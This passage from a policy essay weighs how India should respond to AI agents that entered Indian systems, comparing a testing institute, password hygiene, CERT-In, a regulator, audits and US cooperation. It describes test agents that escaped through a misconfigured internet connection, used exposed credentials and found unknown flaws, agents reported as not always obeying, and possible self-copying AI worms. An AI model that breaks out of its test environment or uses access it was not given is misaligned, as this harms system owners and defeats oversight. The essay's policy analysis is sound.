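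Sandeep Shukla's view that the lesson of October is about organisations "failing to do their job" is a serious challenge to the column. The agents used exposed credentials, and an organisation can replace a leaked password in an afternoon without knowing anything about AI. Poor security is also common well beyond these cases. A manager at the security company Sophos told The Indian Express that in 59 per cent of the incidents it analysed for a 2026 report, the victim did not require any proof of identity besides a password.

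Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, takes a similar view of rogue agents in general. He called them "talented but unsupervised children" and argued that long-established security principles can contain them if applied rigorously. Gopal replies that METR found the agents did not always obey, which makes them harder to control.

Ravindran and Joshi accept the facts behind Shukla's objection, and were especially struck that the agents got in through "ordinary lapses". They disagree with Shukla about what India should spend its effort on. Shukla has the better case for the October incidents, because fixing passwords would have prevented most or all of the intrusions and a testing institute would have prevented none.

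Shukla's account fits the Hugging Face attack less well. The agents also started with exposed credentials there, but they then found previously unknown flaws, which no organisation can patch in advance. A country that prepared only for the October cases would be assuming that agents will not get better at finding such flaws.

Shukla told The Indian Express that security at the affected firms was "terrible" and called for regulators to intervene. They could do so without access to any AI model. For example, CERT-In or an industry regulator could regularly search public code for Indian organisations' passwords and make the owners replace them. That would be cheaper than an institute and could start sooner.

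### What CERT-In managed by itself

CERT-In uncovered the criminal campaign through its own investigations, so India already has some of the capacity proposed in the column. Ravindran and Joshi call this encouraging but point out that the test incidents became known only through the developers.

The difference probably reflects the type of intrusion more than CERT-In's skill. The criminals took money and came back repeatedly, which gave investigators victims to interview and traces to follow. An agent that logs in with a valid password, reads some files and leaves does no visible damage. A larger CERT-In might still miss it unless the targeted organisation was watching for unusual logins.

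Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis told The Indian Express that police investigating such cases need skills in forensics and in comparing logs across systems, which are "still scarce". Mint has reported a large shortage of cybersecurity engineers in India. A new institute would compete with CERT-In for some of the same people, so India may do better to expand CERT-In's investigations first and let the institute concentrate on testing.

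### If foreign companies refuse access

An institute can't examine a closed model properly without its developer's help. If it buys ordinary access, it sees the model only with its safeguards on and learns nothing about unreleased versions. Gopal points out that unless a government requires access, companies decide which outside evaluators get it and can change the terms.

India has already lost access once, though the American government was the cause. Anthropic had let several Indian agencies, including CERT-In, use Claude Mythos under its programme for securing important software. Krishnan said the access stopped when the United States restricted foreigners from using the model. On 25 June he was in Washington asking for protection against "abrupt" cut-offs, and received assurances for trusted partners, according to the news agency ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*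 (2026). Aryan reports that on 13 July India was still negotiating to get the access back.

Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* recommends that India bargain for early access to Mythos, using foreign companies' Indian technology offices, known as global capability centres, as leverage. It is hard to see how India would carry out a threat against those offices, because they employ large numbers of Indians and mostly belong to companies that don't develop leading AI models. India's large market gives the government more to bargain with, especially if a new law requires models to be tested before they are sold there. But a developer might respond by releasing its best models in India later or not at all.

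The think tank also proposes a task force on the threat that leading models pose to critical infrastructure, and closer cooperation with other governments. Britain's experience suggests that companies cooperate with an institute they respect. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Hindustan Times calls probably the most capable in the world, has partnerships with Google DeepMind and other developers. India would have to build some expertise before it could expect companies to cooperate in the same way.

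India could start with open-weight models, which it can test without permission and which are the most likely to run an AI worm. An Indian institute could run a contained test like Anthropic's on each new small model, using simulated Android devices, and publish the results. It could also ask the Toronto team for access to its code once the university has a procedure for vetting researchers.

Some of these models will be Indian. In November the government presented EKA-1, a model with 26 billion parameters that can write and run code and handle multi-step tasks, according to Financial Express. The Bengaluru company Socket AI developed it with support from the government's IndiaAI Mission. It is the same size as the Google model that Anthropic ran on 15 television boxes. Nothing suggests that EKA-1 can copy itself, but the government could have it tested without asking any foreign company.

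Refusal of access is therefore a good objection if the institute plans to test the leading American models from its first day, but a much weaker one if it starts with open-weight models and works up to them.

### A new regulator

In The Indian Express, a former junior IT minister who is now president of the Kerala unit of India's governing BJP argues that voluntary disclosure "is not a governance system". *For AI governance, hard laws over hollow words* proposes a statutory body that could compel disclosure, audit AI systems and restrict them. AI platforms above a certain size would have to report misuse to CERT-In and to a new AI Safety Authority.

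The proposed duty to report deals with the reliance on good faith, since a company that hid an incident would be breaking the law. But the duty covers "detected misuse", and nobody was misusing the agents that entered Indian systems while their own developers were testing them. The law would have to mention such tests expressly. It might also need to require developers to review the tests within days, because a company can't report an incident it has not found.

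CERT-In can already demand information, though it may struggle to enforce a demand against a company with no staff or servers in India. A new body would have the same difficulty unless it could restrict the company's sales there. It would also need technical staff to understand the records a company handed over and check whether they were complete, or it would gain little from receiving more documents than CERT-In does now.

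### Independent audits

Auditors could provide some of that expertise. In a Financial Express opinion column, an investor proposes independent risk assessments for high-impact AI systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and protection for evaluators and employees who raise concerns. Most of the column is about who controls the findings. Companies could correct errors and flag information that would be dangerous to publish, but the auditor would decide the technical conclusions. An independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to leave out, and the published version would include the reasons for any omissions and note serious disagreements.

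This would have improved the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI itself decided what to redact.

Audits suit the problem in the October report better than tests of finished models. An auditor can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet and whether anyone reads the agents' records afterwards. In Anthropic's three incidents, a set-up mistake had left an internet connection open, and a competent inspection beforehand might have caught the mistake.

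The Financial Express columnist acknowledges that India would first have to decide who counts as independent, how auditors disclose conflicts of interest, and what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. A refusal is difficult to deal with when the test environment is in another country. CERT-In's new audit guidelines don't solve this problem because they bind only the auditors it has approved. India could instead accept reports from foreign auditors, provided it had a few people who knew enough to question them.

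### Working with the United States

The unnamed official said the agents that reached Indian organisations came from American companies. In *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, Goswamy (2026) calls the response an early test of whether the two countries "can manage frontier AI risk together". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published the article.

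Cooperation with the United States could be quick and inexpensive. The two governments could agree that when an American developer finds its agent in an Indian system, CERT-In will be told within a day and the developer will keep the relevant records. American officials could help enforce this, which CERT-In could not easily do alone. They could also share the results of tests on models that India can't examine itself.

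But India would depend on another government's goodwill as well as the companies'. After the cut-off in June, Indian officials have good reason to want a fallback. An agreement with Washington would also not protect India from agents from China or criminals using downloaded models.

India can also look for wider partnerships. Before a United Nations summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that countries' capacity to assess and manage AI risks "remains deeply uneven". The summit's organisers wanted to find practical ways of working together and did not plan to negotiate rules. Other groups of countries are already writing standards, and the Hindustan Times article warns that India will have to accept them if it can't test models itself. Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief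 operating officer, has also called for wider consultation on safety rules.

India would need its own experts under any of these routes. A regulator has to understand the records it demands, somebody has to check the auditors, and India would have more to offer the United States as a partner if it could run its own tests. This would take a fairly small team of experts, perhaps inside the planned institute, rather than the large "defence force" in the column's headline.

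### Does the argument need self-propagating malware?

The test incidents alone support every step of the argument: agents entered Indian systems, the owners didn't notice, and the developers held the records and chose to report. The argument doesn't depend on the summary line's claim that someone had found self-propagating malware in India.

Worms affect what kind of capacity India needs. With the test agents, a developer had records and could stop its models. If a criminal built a worm on an open-weight model, no company would be running it, so better reporting rules for OpenAI and Anthropic would not help. CERT-In would have to rely on victims' reports and laboratory research on similar models.

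The possibility of AI worms is therefore a separate reason for India to test open-weight models, and arguably a stronger one than the October intrusions. The evidence for it comes from the laboratory results and from forecasts about small models, which are uncertain but serious enough to justify a modest programme of tests. Claiming that such worms are already spreading in India does not strengthen the case for testing, and could lead officials to search for a worm while the passwords the agents used to get in are still exposed.
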